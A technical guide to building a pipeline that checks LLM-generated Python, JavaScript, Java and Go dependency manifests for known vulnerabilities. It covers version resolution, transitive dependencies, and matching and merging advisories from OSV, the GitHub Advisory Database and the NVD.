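| Specifier | Newest match in the 4.8 series | Vulnerable copy of libwebp? |
|---|---|---|
| `==4.8.0` | None | Nothing to install |
| `==4.8.0.*` | 4.8.0.76 | Yes |
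| `~=4.8.0` | 4.8.1.78 | No |

The installable files for opencv-python include an image library called libwebp. Version 4.8.1.78 of opencv-python replaced a copy of libwebp that had a serious vulnerability. A pipeline that repairs the line by adding the missing fourth number will report a vulnerable dependency, while one that accepts any later 4.8 release will not.

Comparing versions as plain text can make a real version look invalid. Django published its 4.2 release as "4.2", which doesn't match "4.2.0" as text, although Python's zero-padding rule treats the two as equal. In PinTrace, 4.2.0 makes up 43% of the Django versions that models wrote. That version has several known vulnerabilities, yet it isn't among the study's five most frequent vulnerable pairs. A text comparison could explain its absence, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Python's packaging library compares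 versions correctly, and a pipeline should use it for both the release list and the advisories.

When uv's `--exclude-newer` option hides a release, the error message omits the cutoff date, so a version released after that date looks the same as one that never existed. The pipeline should check each failed version against the full release list and label it "released later" or "never released".

Versions that do not exist should be listed as invalid in the main result, with no vulnerability verdict, because the package can't be installed until the developer replaces the version. A second calculation can replace these versions using a fixed rule, to show how much the replacements change the result.

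### Keeping the four groups apart

Every package in the results should carry a label for where its version came from: pinned, ranged, fallback or invalid. For the constructed answer, with releases and advisories as of 1 March 2026, the record would look like this:

| Package | Source of version | Version checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests | Pinned | 2.31.0 | Vulnerable |
| pyyaml | Ranged | 6.0.3 | No match; 6 of 12 allowed versions vulnerable |
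| flask | Fallback | 3.1.3 | No match |
| opencv-python | Invalid | None | Install fails; vulnerable if repaired to 4.8.0.76 |

A study should publish the number of packages and the number of vulnerable ones for each group and model. The model chose the exact version only in the pinned group. In the ranged group, the version depends on both the model's limits and the versions available in the registry. In the fallback group, the model chose only the package.

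Before publishing a ranking of models, researchers can rerun the lookup on the same model outputs with a second fallback rule, such as using the newest release as of the day of generation instead of the snapshot date. If the order of the models changes, the ranking depends on the fallback rule, and the study should report both rankings.

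## Resolving transitive dependencies

The versions chosen so far cover only the packages that the model named. Resolution is the process of choosing a version for every package in the full set, including transitive dependencies. For the constructed web-service answer, without its OpenCV line and its invented name, three named packages become fifteen on Python 3.9:

| Named package | Packages it adds |
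|---|---|
| requests 2.31.0 | certifi, charset-normalizer, idna, urllib3 |
| flask 3.1.3 | blinker, click, importlib-metadata, itsdangerous, jinja2, markupsafe, werkzeug, zipp |
| pyyaml 6.0.3 | none |

A check that stops at the named packages would miss a flaw in Werkzeug, which handles the service's web requests.

### How much an installer adds

Vangala and Malik studied projects written by coding agents. For each project that eventually ran, they divided the number of installed packages by the number in the agent's first manifest. The mean ratio was 2.06 for Python, 3.97 for Java and 11.40 for JavaScript, where a manifest with three packages could lead to more than 140 installed ones. Their prompt told the agents to list transitive dependencies too, so an agent that fully complied would have had a ratio of about 1. Prompts without that instruction would probably give higher ratios.

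An earlier study from the same group, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, reports that projects needed 13.5 times as many packages as they declared. This figure is hard to rely on because the paper gives two sets of ratios that disagree:

| Language | 2025 paper, chart | 2025 paper, formula | 2026 follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2.5 | 12.3 | 2.06 |
| JavaScript | 1.0 | 9.7 | 11.40 |
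| Java | 9.5 | 18.4 | 3.97 |

The headline figure is the plain average of the three numbers in the formula, while the numbers in the chart average about 4.3. The paper suggests that the chart's JavaScript count may have included only direct dependencies. The researchers also used different methods for different languages. They recorded the packages that Python programs loaded while running, but took the whole dependency tree for JavaScript and Java.

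In one of the paper's examples, a Python project declared scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib and loaded 52 packages. Installing those three normally results in fewer than 20 packages in total. The count probably includes software already on the test machine, so the 2026 ratios are the better reference.

An advisory match in the full set of installed packages means that the vulnerable code is present, but it may never run. In the 2026 study, the JavaScript programs never opened about 22% of their installed packages during the test run.

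### How installers choose versions

Python's pip and uv install one version of each package. They start with the newest version that the manifest allows, read its requirements and repeat the process for each new package. If two requirements conflict, the installer goes back and tries another version (backtracking). pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* notes that the problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that the time needed can grow extremely fast with the number of packages. Most manifests resolve without trouble, but in a large study a few are likely to never finish.

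A manifest can also have several valid solutions. In an example from Astral, the newest versions of two packages can't be installed together, so the resolver must use an older version of one of them, and resolvers may differ in which one. Pip's choice depends partly on the order of the lines in the manifest. A pipeline should therefore keep the model's line order and record the resolver it used and its version.

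Go uses minimal version selection. A go.mod file gives the lowest acceptable version of each module it requires. Go collects these minimums from the project's go.mod file and those of the modules it requires, then uses the highest one for each module. It ignores newer releases that nothing requires. *Minimal Version Selection* (research!rsc, 2018), the blog post that set out the rule, states the aim that a project built tomorrow should use the same versions as today.

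This small graph, adapted from an example in the module reference published by Go, shows the difference:

```
project        requires  A >= 1.2,  B >= 1.2
A 1.2          requires  C >= 1.3
B 1.2 and 1.3  require   C >= 1.4
C 1.3 and 1.4  require   D >= 1.2

newest releases: A 1.2, B 1.3, C 1.4, D 1.3
```

| Module | Go's rule | pip's or uv's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.3 |
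| C | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| D | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Only the Go user gets a vulnerable version if D 1.3 fixes a vulnerability in D 1.2, and only the Python user does if D 1.3 introduced the vulnerability. The resolution date also matters much more for Python, because a new release of D would change the pip column but not the Go column.

Java's Maven uses the version declared nearest to the project in the dependency tree, or the one declared first if two are equally near. If the packages in the graph named plain Maven versions, A and B would be equally near, so Maven would take C 1.3 from A without reporting an error, even though B was written for 1.4. A version that the model writes directly in pom.xml is nearest, so it overrides any other version of that package in the tree.

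JavaScript's npm can install several versions of one package side by side. If A needed exactly C 1.3 and B needed exactly C 1.4, npm would install both. A project can therefore contain a patched and a vulnerable copy of the same package, so the pipeline has to look up every copy. npm can still fail to find a compatible set of versions, mainly when a plugin requires the project to use a particular version of another package.

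### Why one manifest needs one solution

Resolving each package once and reusing the result for every answer that names it can produce a set of dependencies that cannot be installed. pip's *Dependency Resolution* gives a made-up example in which a user asks for package_coffee 0.44.1 and package_tea 4.3.0. The coffee package requires package_water 2.4.2 or later, but below 3.0.0, while the tea package requires exactly 2.3.1. Each can be installed on its own, but pip cannot install them together. A pipeline that merged the two separate results would list two versions of package_water, although an ordinary Python environment can contain only one.

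The same problem affects fallback versions. Pinning every unversioned package to its newest release before resolution can create conflicts that a real user would never see. If the user pins only the coffee package, pip can choose tea 4.4.3, which works with package_water 2.6.1. The pipeline should therefore give the resolver the model's version specifiers and let it choose the remaining versions.

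### Ways to obtain the graph

| Method | Cost per answer | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed graphs from deps.dev | One request per package | Ignores the other packages in the manifest; one fixed platform |
| Resolver without installation | Usually seconds | Wrong platform settings; packages that need building |
| Installation in a container | Often minutes, plus disk space | Missing system libraries; leftover packages |

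**Precomputed graphs.** For a given package version in npm, Maven, PyPI or Rust's Cargo, deps.dev returns a resolved dependency graph that should resemble an installation on a generic 64-bit Linux system with no other dependencies present. Callers can't specify a Python version, an optional extra or a past date. Individual packages in the graph can carry error messages, and the pipeline has to check for them because an error may mean that the whole graph is wrong. The advisories that deps.dev lists for a version don't include those that affect its dependencies.

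These graphs are good for a quick estimate, or for answers that name only one package. They can't show whether a whole manifest installs.

**A resolver run without installation.** This is the best default for a large study. The commands from the previous stage work here once `--no-deps` is gone:

```
uv pip compile requirements.txt --only-binary :all: \
    --python-version 3.9 --python-platform linux \
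    --exclude-newer 2026-03-01T00:00:00Z

npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts \
    --before=2026-03-01T00:00:00Z

mvn dependency:tree
go list -m all
```

Maven and Go rarely need a date limit because their files usually specify particular versions. A go.mod file written by a model may need repair before its dependencies can be resolved. Since Go 1.17, the file also lists the indirect modules that the program uses, and most Go commands report an error if information is missing. Running `go mod tidy` on a copy adds the missing lines, and the pipeline should record that the original was incomplete.

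Resolving a Python manifest can run code from the packages in it. Some packages are published only as source files, and the resolver may have to build them to determine their dependencies, for example by running `setup.py`. This is dangerous in a study of generated code because attackers may have registered some of the package names that the models declare. The `--only-binary :all:` option prevents such builds, but it also excludes releases that have no prebuilt file, so the resolver may choose another version or fail. The pipeline can rerun the failures with builds allowed, inside a disposable container that has no credentials and can reach only the registry.

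**A real installation** gives the most faithful list. Vangala and Malik used a fresh container for every project and used the package manager to list what had been installed. For Python, they compared the output of `pip list` before and after installation. This is resource-intensive, and package code may run during installation, so it is best used to check a random sample of the resolver's results.

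None of these methods shows that the program works. If the pipeline repairs the constructed answer by setting OpenCV to 4.8.0.76, the resolver will pair it with NumPy 2.0.2 on Python 3.9. That OpenCV release sets no upper limit on the NumPy version, but it was built for NumPy 1 and fails to import with NumPy 2.

### Python version and platform

The assumed Python version affects which packages are installed and at which versions. The constructed answer installs fifteen packages on Python 3.9 but would install thirteen on Python 3.12, where Flask does not need importlib-metadata, which brings in zipp. Python 3.9 also limits click to version 8.1.8, because later releases require Python 3.10 or later.

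The resolved dependencies can also depend on the operating system and processor, because some requirements apply to only one system and prebuilt package files are often specific to a platform. Astral cites a PyTorch 2.4.0 file that works only with Python 3.12 on Linux machines with ARM processors. A study should use the Python version in the answer's Dockerfile if there is one, and otherwise the same version and platform for every model.

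Wang and colleagues repeated their static compatibility check on several Python versions. With version comments, DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate fell from 90.77% on Python 3.10 to 34.19% on 3.12, while GPT-5.4's rose from 74.78% to 78.72%.

Their figures show that the ranking of the models changes with the Python version, although they conclude that it stays the same. GPT-5.4 ranks seventh on Python 3.10 and first on 3.12, and Qwen3-30B moves from last to second. They also treat vulnerability as independent of the Python version, which is true for the exact package versions they looked up but not for versions that a resolver chooses.

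### When packages do not install together

Installation often failed in the main PinTrace experiment. For each answer, Wang and colleagues created a new Python 3.12 environment and tried to install all the named libraries at once. The table gives the number of failures per 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Import comments | requirements.txt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 124 | 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 241 | 221 |
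| Qwen3-30B | 253 | 327 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 343 | 118 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 388 | 174 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 400 | 136 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 406 | 219 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 452 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 462 | 309 |
| Qwen3-235B | 472 | 229 |

Overall, installation failed for 35% of the answers with import comments and 21% of those with a manifest. Under the comment prompt, version conflicts were the most common cause for every model, accounting for 84 to 249 failures each. Another 8 to 134 failures per model came from older releases that need distutils, which Python 3.12 removed. Those releases might well install on Python 3.10, so these failures depend on the researchers' choice of environment as well as the model's choice of version.

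The fallback to the newest release probably caused some of the conflicts. According to the paper, the newest releases install successfully by construction, but GPT-5.4 had 129 failures under the manifest prompt, and about 94% of its versions there came from the fallback. Only about 31 of its library uses had no valid version, so nearly 100 of the failed answers must have contained only versions that exist. Two packages' newest releases may each install alone but conflict with each other, because maintainers take time to support new releases of the packages they depend on. If the installer had been free to choose versions, it would have tried older ones.

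To test whether the versions were at fault, the researchers kept the code fixed and replaced the failing versions with releases up to three steps earlier or later. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of eligible answers, depending on the model. Only five of the 746 repaired answers gained a new vulnerability. However, the test excluded answers that already had a vulnerable version, so it doesn't show how repairs would change the overall vulnerability rate.

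### What to record when there is no solution

An answer that can't be resolved has no list of transitive dependencies. The pipeline must not store this as an empty list, since an empty list would look like a clean result. It should store the error message and one of these labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Missing | A package or version does not exist |
| Conflict | No set of versions meets all the requirements |
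| Wrong environment | No release fits the assumed Python version or platform |
| Build failure | A package's own build script failed |
| Unfinished | The resolver reached a time or search limit |

The last label needs to stay separate from "conflict". Pip reports ResolutionImpossible when the requirements contradict each other and ResolutionTooDeep when it reaches its search limit. After ResolutionTooDeep, a solution may still exist, and a rerun with a higher limit or another resolver might find it.

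The pipeline can still look up the versions the model wrote, but it should mark any matches as "not installable as written". This affects many results. Under the comment prompt, PinTrace classed 517 of Qwen3-235B's 1,000 answers as exposed to a vulnerable version, counting both fallback versions and those the model wrote. Of these, 366 also failed the compatibility check, which covers code errors as well as failed installations. Many of the 366 would probably not have installed vulnerable software without further edits.

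A separate calculation can estimate which package versions a user would have after fixing a version conflict. One simple rule is to drop the version limits on the packages named in the conflict and resolve again. The results should separate these repaired answers from those that resolved as written.

### Who chose the vulnerable version

Once the full set includes transitive packages, a vulnerable version may have little to do with the model. The pipeline can sort the findings by rerunning the resolver with the affected versions excluded:

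```
function attribute(package, advisory, answer):
    if answer fixes the exact version of package:
        return "chosen"

    bad = versions of package that advisory affects

    if resolve(answer, excluding bad) succeeds:
        return "free"

    if resolve(answer without version limits,
               excluding bad) succeeds:
        return "forced"

    return "no clean version"
```

A finding is "chosen" if the model wrote the vulnerable version itself. It is "forced" if the model's version limits on other packages, or a range on the package itself, rule out every unaffected version. For example, requests 2.28.2 requires a urllib3 version below 1.27, but the fix for the urllib3 flaw CVE-2025-50181 first appeared in 2.5.0. A model that writes `requests==2.28.2` without mentioning urllib3 therefore still forces the user to install a vulnerable version of it.

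A "free" finding means the resolver could have used an unaffected version under the same limits. This should be uncommon in Python, where the newest release usually has the fixes, and more common in Go, which keeps the lowest version that meets the requirements. The last label covers packages for which no unaffected version fits even without the model's version limits, so only the model's choice of packages matters.

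Only packages with a match need the extra runs. In uv, a constraints file can exclude the affected versions without adding anything to the installation. Every run must use the same date limit and platform as the original run. If a run times out, the finding should remain unlabelled.

In Go, a version in go.mod is only a minimum. If another module requires a higher version, Go uses that one instead of the version the model wrote. A Go finding therefore counts as "chosen" only when the final list contains the model's version.

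The prompt can also change how a vulnerability is labeled. An agent that pins its transitive dependencies, as Vangala and Malik's prompt required, chooses those versions too. The same vulnerable version of urllib3 would be labeled "chosen" if the manifest pins it and "forced" if the manifest leaves it out. Studies that compare prompts should therefore also report the total across all labels.

Storing the dependency path to each package also helps. The output of `uv pip compile` lists which packages required each dependency, so a developer can see that both Jinja2 and Werkzeug require markupsafe. The pipeline should record both parents but count markupsafe once.

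PinTrace gives no figures for vulnerabilities in transitive dependencies. Wang and colleagues installed the transitive packages during their compatibility check but did not check them for known vulnerabilities, so their vulnerability rates leave out vulnerable transitive packages that the models' pinned versions required.

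## Looking versions up in OSV, the GitHub Advisory Database and the NVD

Each answer that resolved is now a list of packages with exact versions, which the pipeline can compare with published advisories. The three usual databases overlap heavily because GitHub and the NVD both draw on CVE records, and OSV imports GitHub's advisories. Adding up the matches from all three will therefore count many vulnerabilities more than once.

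| Database | Who writes the records | How a record identifies software |
|---|---|---|
| OSV | Other databases; OSV imports or converts their records | Ecosystem and package name, such as PyPI and requests |
| GitHub Advisory Database | Maintainers and other contributors, with review by GitHub staff | Ecosystem and package name |
| NVD | The organisations that assign CVEs; NIST staff add details to some | A CPE name, built from a vendor and a product |

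OSV is the best place to look up a version of a package from PyPI, npm or a similar registry. The GitHub Advisory Database adds the review status of each advisory, and the NVD is mainly useful for extra severity scores.

### What OSV contains

Google runs OSV, but most of its records come from elsewhere. OSV's *Data sources* lists the GitHub Advisory Database, the Python community's PyPI Advisory Database, and databases for Go and Rust, among others. A record's ID prefix shows its origin: GHSA for GitHub, PYSEC for PyPI, GO for Go, and RUSTSEC for Rust. OSV also converts notices from Debian and Alpine Linux, which matter for container base images.

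According to OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OSV expands version ranges in imported records into lists of releases where it can, and repeatedly recalculates which records describe the same vulnerability. It also rejects records that fail its quality checks, so a record can exist in its original database but be missing from OSV. Delay is a smaller problem, since OSV aims to have its sources no more than 15 minutes out of date 99.5% of the time.

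### Reading a record

Chang and Cox (2026), in *Open Source Vulnerability format*, define the fields that all these databases share. This is a shortened version of a GitHub advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9hjg-9r4m-mvj7* (2025), about a flaw that can make requests send a user's stored login details to the wrong server:

```
{
  "id": "GHSA-9hjg-9r4m-mvj7",
  "published": "2025-06-09T19:06:08Z",
  "aliases": ["CVE-2024-47081", ...],
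  "affected": [{
    "package": {"ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "requests"},
    "ranges": [{
      "type": "ECOSYSTEM",
      "events": [{"introduced": "0"}, {"fixed": "2.32.4"}]
    }],
    "versions": ["0.0.1", ..., "2.31.0", ..., "2.32.3"]
  }],
  "severity": [{
    "type": "CVSS_V3",
    "score": "CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:H/..."
  }]
}
```

The package field needs both an ecosystem and a name because packages in different registries can share a name. The zlib packages on npm and PyPI, for example, are different libraries with different flaws. PyPI names appear in their normalized form.

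Each range is a timeline of events. An `introduced` event gives the first vulnerable version, and "0" stands for a point before every release. A `fixed` event gives the first repaired version, so requests 2.32.4 is outside the range above. Some records instead have a `last_affected` event, which gives the last version known to be vulnerable, and that version is inside the range. Chang and Cox strongly prefer `fixed`, because every release after a `last_affected` version counts as unaffected even if nobody has repaired the flaw.

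The range type sets the rule for ordering versions. SEMVER means the three-part scheme common in JavaScript, ECOSYSTEM means the registry's own rules, and GIT means the events are commits in a source repository. The `versions` field lists each vulnerable release, so a program can check a version without knowing the ordering rules.

The `aliases` field lists the IDs of other records for the same vulnerability. If the `withdrawn` field contains a date, the database that published the record has retracted it.

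### The matching algorithm

A version matches if it is in the `versions` list or falls inside any range. The algorithm here follows the published pseudocode, except that it skips withdrawn records and Git ranges to suit package lookups. It also leaves out a fourth kind of event, `limit`, which is mainly for Git ranges.

```
function matches(package, v, record):
    if record.withdrawn is set:
        return false
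    for entry in record.affected:
        if entry.package is not package: continue
        if v is in entry.versions: return true
        for range in entry.ranges:
            if range.type is not GIT and in_range(v, range.events):
                return true
    return false

function in_range(v, events):
    vulnerable = false
    for e in events, sorted by version:
        if e is "introduced" and v >= e.version:
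            vulnerable = true
        if e is "fixed" and v >= e.version:
            vulnerable = false
        if e is "last_affected" and v > e.version:
            vulnerable = false
    return vulnerable
```

For requests 2.31.0, the ecosystem and name match the record, which lists the version, so the function returns true immediately. The range would give the same result, because the `introduced` event sets `vulnerable` to true and the `fixed` event leaves it unchanged, as 2.31.0 is lower than 2.32.4.

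The loop also handles flaws that return after a fix. In Chang and Cox's example, a flaw is introduced in 1.0.0, fixed in 1.0.2, introduced again in 3.0.0 and fixed in 3.2.5. Only the first two events apply to version 2.0.0, so the loop marks it as not vulnerable. A shortcut that keeps only the first introduction and the last fix would wrongly flag it.

Comparing versions as plain text would cause errors here too: "2.4.0" sorts after "2.32.4", which would clear a requests release from 2014.

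At least two more vulnerabilities match requests 2.31.0:

| Vulnerability | Records for the PyPI package | First fixed version | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-35195 | GHSA-9wx4-h78v-vm56, PYSEC-2026-1873 | 2.32.0 | 20 May 2024 |
| CVE-2024-47081 | GHSA-9hjg-9r4m-mvj7, PYSEC-2026-1872 | 2.32.4 | 9 June 2025 |
| CVE-2026-25645 | PYSEC-2026-2275 | 2.33.0 | 25 March 2026 |

The first, described in OSV's *GHSA-9wx4-h78v-vm56* (2024), can leave certificate checks off for later requests to a server once a program has turned them off for one request. The third affects only programs that call the helper function `extract_zipped_paths()` directly. Normal use of requests is unaffected, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2275* (2026). Very little generated code is likely to call that function, but a version lookup flags every program that pins requests 2.31.0.

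### Querying OSV

A single query goes to the `/v1/query` endpoint:

```
{"package": {"ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "requests"},
 "version": "2.31.0"}
```

The package can also be given as a package URL (purl), a standard one-line identifier such as `pkg:pypi/requests@2.31.0`. OSV's *POST /v1/query* warns that a request with the version in both the purl and the separate version field returns an error, and that ecosystem names are case-sensitive (`PyPI`, not `pypi`). OSV matches version strings loosely, so a match isn't evidence that the version exists. The pipeline should check that with the registry before querying OSV.

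A large study should use `/v1/querybatch`, which takes many queries at once. The pipeline first deduplicates its package-version pairs, since thousands of answers will include the same few releases of requests and numpy. According to OSV's *POST /v1/querybatch*, results come back in the order of the queries, but with only the ID and modification date of each record. The pipeline then has to fetch each distinct record once by its ID.

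Long results arrive in pages. A batch splits when one query has more than 1,000 matches or the whole batch has more than 3,000, and each unfinished query gets its own token for the next page:

```
function match_ids(pairs):                   # distinct pairs only
    pending = [(pair, no token) for pair in pairs]
    while pending is not empty:
        results = POST pending to /v1/querybatch
        again = []
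        for each (pair, result), in order:
            ids[pair] += IDs in result
            if result has next_page_token:
                again += (pair, next_page_token)
        pending = again
    return ids
```

For single queries, OSV also sends a token when a search takes longer than 20 seconds. That response may contain only the token and no vulnerabilities. A pipeline that treats it as an empty result will record a vulnerable package as clean.

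OSV has no rate limit, but downloading its data is usually better for research because the whole study then uses one fixed set of advisories, and other researchers can repeat the lookup on the same data. OSV publishes an `all.zip` file for each ecosystem, and a pipeline can group the PyPI records by package name and run the matching function itself. OSV updates these files continuously, so the researcher should keep the download along with its date and hash.

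The downloads used to build a local index include withdrawn records, which the API leaves out, so the function above checks for them. When a database that OSV imports from a Git repository deletes a record, OSV currently keeps its copy and treats it as valid. A sensible test is to run a few hundred pairs through both the local index and the API and look into every difference.

### The GitHub Advisory Database

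GitHub has three types of advisory. GitHub staff check each reviewed advisory and tie it to a package and version range in a supported ecosystem. Unreviewed advisories come automatically from the NVD's feed, and most don't list a package. Malware advisories cover packages published to do harm.

Outsiders can suggest corrections to the GitHub Advisory Database. OpenSSF's *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* reports more than 1,800 proposed edits after GitHub opened the database to them. GitHub publishes the advisories as OSV-format files in a public repository, and OSV imports the reviewed ones from there. The requests advisory, for example, comes from a folder called `github-reviewed`. OSV gets malware advisories through a separate project that collects reports of malicious packages.

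Unreviewed advisories are of little use for a version lookup because they list no package to compare. They can still show that a vulnerability is public but GitHub has not yet mapped it to a package. A pipeline that counts these cases as "no vulnerability found" will make recent releases look safer than they are.

GitHub's API also accepts direct queries, with an `affects` parameter that takes up to 1,000 packages, with or without versions. By default the API returns only reviewed advisories and leaves out malware, which needs a separate request with `type=malware`. Its ecosystem names also differ from OSV's. For example, Python packages are under `pip`, not `PyPI`.

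### The NVD and its CPE names

The NVD lists every published CVE. The record starts with what the submitter wrote, usually a description, references and often a severity score. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, then adds details to some records, a step it calls enrichment. One of these details is a list of affected products in a naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). The name for the Python library PyYAML looks like this:

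```
cpe:2.3:a:pyyaml:pyyaml:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*
```

The "a" stands for application, and the next two parts are the vendor and the product. The asterisks mean any version, edition, language and so on. No part of the name identifies a registry, so a pipeline that starts from a PyPI name has to guess the vendor and the product. These are `palletsprojects` and `flask` for flask, and `palletsprojects` and `jinja` for jinja2. A wrong guess usually finds nothing, and a search on the product name alone may find unrelated software.

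A vulnerability record can also list products that contain the affected library. OSV's *CVE-2020-1747*, built from the CVE data on a PyYAML flaw, lists an Oracle telecommunications product. Such entries help companies that run the Oracle product, but they make package lookups harder.

OSV converts many CVE records to its own format, but this doesn't solve the problem. OSV's *CVE-2024-47081* (2025) covers the same requests flaw as the GitHub advisory, but it has no PyPI package, only a Git range and source-code tags such as `v2.31.0`, so a PyPI query will not return it. Matching on the tags would also be unreliable, because its list has no tags for 2.21.0, 2.22.0 or 2.23.0, which the GitHub advisory lists as vulnerable.

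The safest way to use the NVD's API here is to look up CVEs by number. The pipeline finds vulnerabilities through OSV, takes their CVE numbers from the aliases, and queries the NVD only for those.

### What changed at the NVD in April 2026

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every CVE, but it could not keep up with submissions. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year before. NIST enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 remained.

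Since 15 April 2026, NIST has enriched CVEs that meet its priority criteria and labelled the rest "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". The criteria cover vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which the US government lists in its KEV catalogue, and also draw on a definition of critical software. NIST moved unenriched CVEs that the NVD published before 1 March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. This does not apply to CVEs in the KEV catalogue (The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone can ask NIST by email to enrich a particular CVE.

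NIST also stopped routinely scoring CVEs that already have a score from the submitter. It now reanalyses a changed record only if the change materially affects the details NIST added.

For example, in May 2026, NVD's *CVE-2024-47081 Detail*, which covers the requests flaw published in June 2025, had no list of affected software, so a search by CPE name would have missed the flaw. The page also had no NIST score under the newest version of CVSS. OSV, however, had the exact list of vulnerable releases.

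The new rules make CPE searches miss more vulnerabilities, probably especially in small libraries, which are unlikely to meet the priority criteria. A study that uses CPE matches to track vulnerability rates in generated code over time could therefore find a fall after April 2026 that is unrelated to the models. The rules also make the NVD's scores less independent. GitHub assigns CVEs for many open-source projects, so the score on an NVD page for a vulnerability in a Python package may be GitHub's own.

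NIST says the arrangement is meant to stabilise the program while it builds automated systems, so further changes are likely. The pipeline should save each CVE's status label and the source of each score on the snapshot date, rather than assume the April rules still apply.

### Merging the records

Records need merging because several can describe the same vulnerability. A sample response in OSV's documentation for batch queries lists ten IDs for jinja2 2.4.1, five from GitHub and five from the PyPI database, and both sets describe the same five vulnerabilities. Similarly, the five known records for requests 2.31.0 describe only three vulnerabilities.

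The pipeline should group two records if either lists the other as an alias, merge any groups that share a record, and count each resulting group as one vulnerability. Chang and Cox define aliases as working in both directions and in chains, so if A is an alias of B and B is an alias of C, all three belong together. Counting CVE numbers instead can give the wrong total, since some records have none and others have two. Their example from the Rust database is a single integer overflow with two CVE numbers.

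Two other fields, `related` and `upstream`, look similar but should not be used to merge records. The `related` field links similar but different flaws. The `upstream` field links a product's record to flaws in software that the product contains, and one such record may cover several flaws. For example, a record hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the GitHub, CVE and PyPI database IDs for CVE-2024-35195 as upstream of another product.

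An API lookup can hide disagreements between sources, because it returns only the records that match. If GitHub's range includes a version and the PyPI database's range does not, the pipeline sees one ordinary match. It therefore has to fetch the aliases of every match and test the version against each:

```
function combine(package, version, records):
    for group in groups_linked_by_alias(records):
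        verdicts = {}
        for r in group, if r names package in a package range:
            verdicts[r.source] = matches(package, version, r)

        if verdicts is empty: continue
        group.result    = verdict of the most preferred source
        group.disagree  = verdicts are not all the same
        group.published = earliest date in the group
        group.severity  = first score in preferred order,
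                          or MISSING
        save group with every source's range and score
```

The input should include every record for the package, which a local index supplies, as well as the aliases of those records.

A reasonable order of preference for version ranges is the language's own database, then GitHub's reviewed advisories, then the NVD. The language's database comes first because people who know the language's packaging maintain it, and the NVD comes last because its CPE names make it the hardest to apply. For npm and Maven, which have no separate database among OSV's sources, GitHub's advisories come first. The order should stay the same for the whole study, and the lack of a record in one source should not count as evidence against the others. For example, the PyPI database's record of the June 2025 flaw in requests, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1872* (2026), has a publication date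 of 7 July 2026, so a pipeline that relied on that database alone could have missed the flaw for over a year.

Sources can also agree because they repeat the same assessment. PYSEC-2026-1872 has the same text as GitHub's record, so the two probably come from one assessment.

### A disagreement over PyYAML

CVE-2020-1747 lets an attacker run code through a crafted YAML file. The sources gave different ranges for it:

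| Source | Vulnerable versions | PyYAML 3.13 | PyYAML 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI Advisory Database | 5.1 up to, but not including, 5.3.1 | No match | Match |
| CPE range in the CVE data | 5.1 up to, but not including, 5.3.1 | No match | Match |
| Tag list that OSV built for the CVE record | 5.1 to 5.2 | No match | No match |
| GitHub, as of May 2024 | Everything before 5.3.1 | Match | Match |

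The first row comes from CIRCL's *PYSEC-2020-96* and the last from Ecosyste.ms, an open index of package data. The narrower range is probably right to exclude 3.13, because the flaw is in a loader that PyYAML introduced in version 5.1. The tag list wrongly omits 5.3, which is inside the range in the same record.

With the order of preference above, the pipeline would flag PyYAML 5.3 for this CVE but not 3.13. Version 3.13 would still count as vulnerable because its ordinary `yaml.load` function can run code from an untrusted file, which is a separate vulnerability, CVE-2017-18342. The disagreement therefore changes only the number of vulnerabilities counted for 3.13. In the constructed answer, `pyyaml>=5.1` allows only versions on which the PyPI and GitHub ranges agree.

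GitHub's record changed again in October 2024, so its range may be different now. For this reason, a study should save every range with the date of the lookup. It should also report how many groups had a disagreement, and what the vulnerability rate would be if a match in any source counted. If that rate is close to the one found using the order of preference, the order hardly matters.

### Severity scores

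OSV stores CVSS scores as vectors, which are strings of ratings such as AC:H for high attack complexity. The pipeline needs a CVSS library to convert a vector into a numeric score. The vector for CVE-2024-35195 gives a score of 5.6, which is rated Medium.

Sources often rate the same flaw differently. For the helper-function flaw in requests, the PyPI database's record has a score of 5.5, while OSV's *CVE-2026-25645* (2026), based on a CVE record that GitHub assigned, has 4.4. In the vector for the lower score, the attack is more complex and requires a user to take part. Both scores are Medium, so the choice of record would change an average score but not a table of severity levels.

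The pipeline should choose scores using one order of preference and, where possible, one CVSS version. It should keep the other scores in the record. If no source gives a score, the pipeline should record the severity as missing, not as Low or zero.

Suppose a study finds 100 vulnerabilities, of which 30 are High or Critical, 50 are lower and 20 have no score. High or Critical vulnerabilities make up 30% of the total, but 37.5% of those with a score. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on the severity of the 20 without scores. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate these figures, and will matter more if unscored CVEs become more common at the NVD.

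### Malicious packages

A record of a malicious package describes software that somebody wrote or altered to attack its users, whereas an ordinary advisory describes a mistake in useful software. A newer version usually fixes a mistake, but a malicious package often has no repaired version, and it may do harm during installation, before the program runs. A developer who has installed one should treat the computer and any passwords on it as compromised.

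OSV's records of malicious packages have IDs that start with MAL and come from OpenSSF's Malicious Packages Repository. They use the same format and matching function as other OSV records, but they usually have no CVE number or CVSS score. A pipeline that keeps only records with a CVE, or only those rated High or Critical, will drop them without warning.

Some records cover every version of a package created only for an attack. Others cover only the releases of a legitimate package that an attacker published after taking over a maintainer's account. In September 2025, for example, attackers published a malicious version 5.6.1 of chalk, a very popular npm package for coloured text. Flagging every version of chalk because of that release would be a mistake, so a check still has to compare version numbers.

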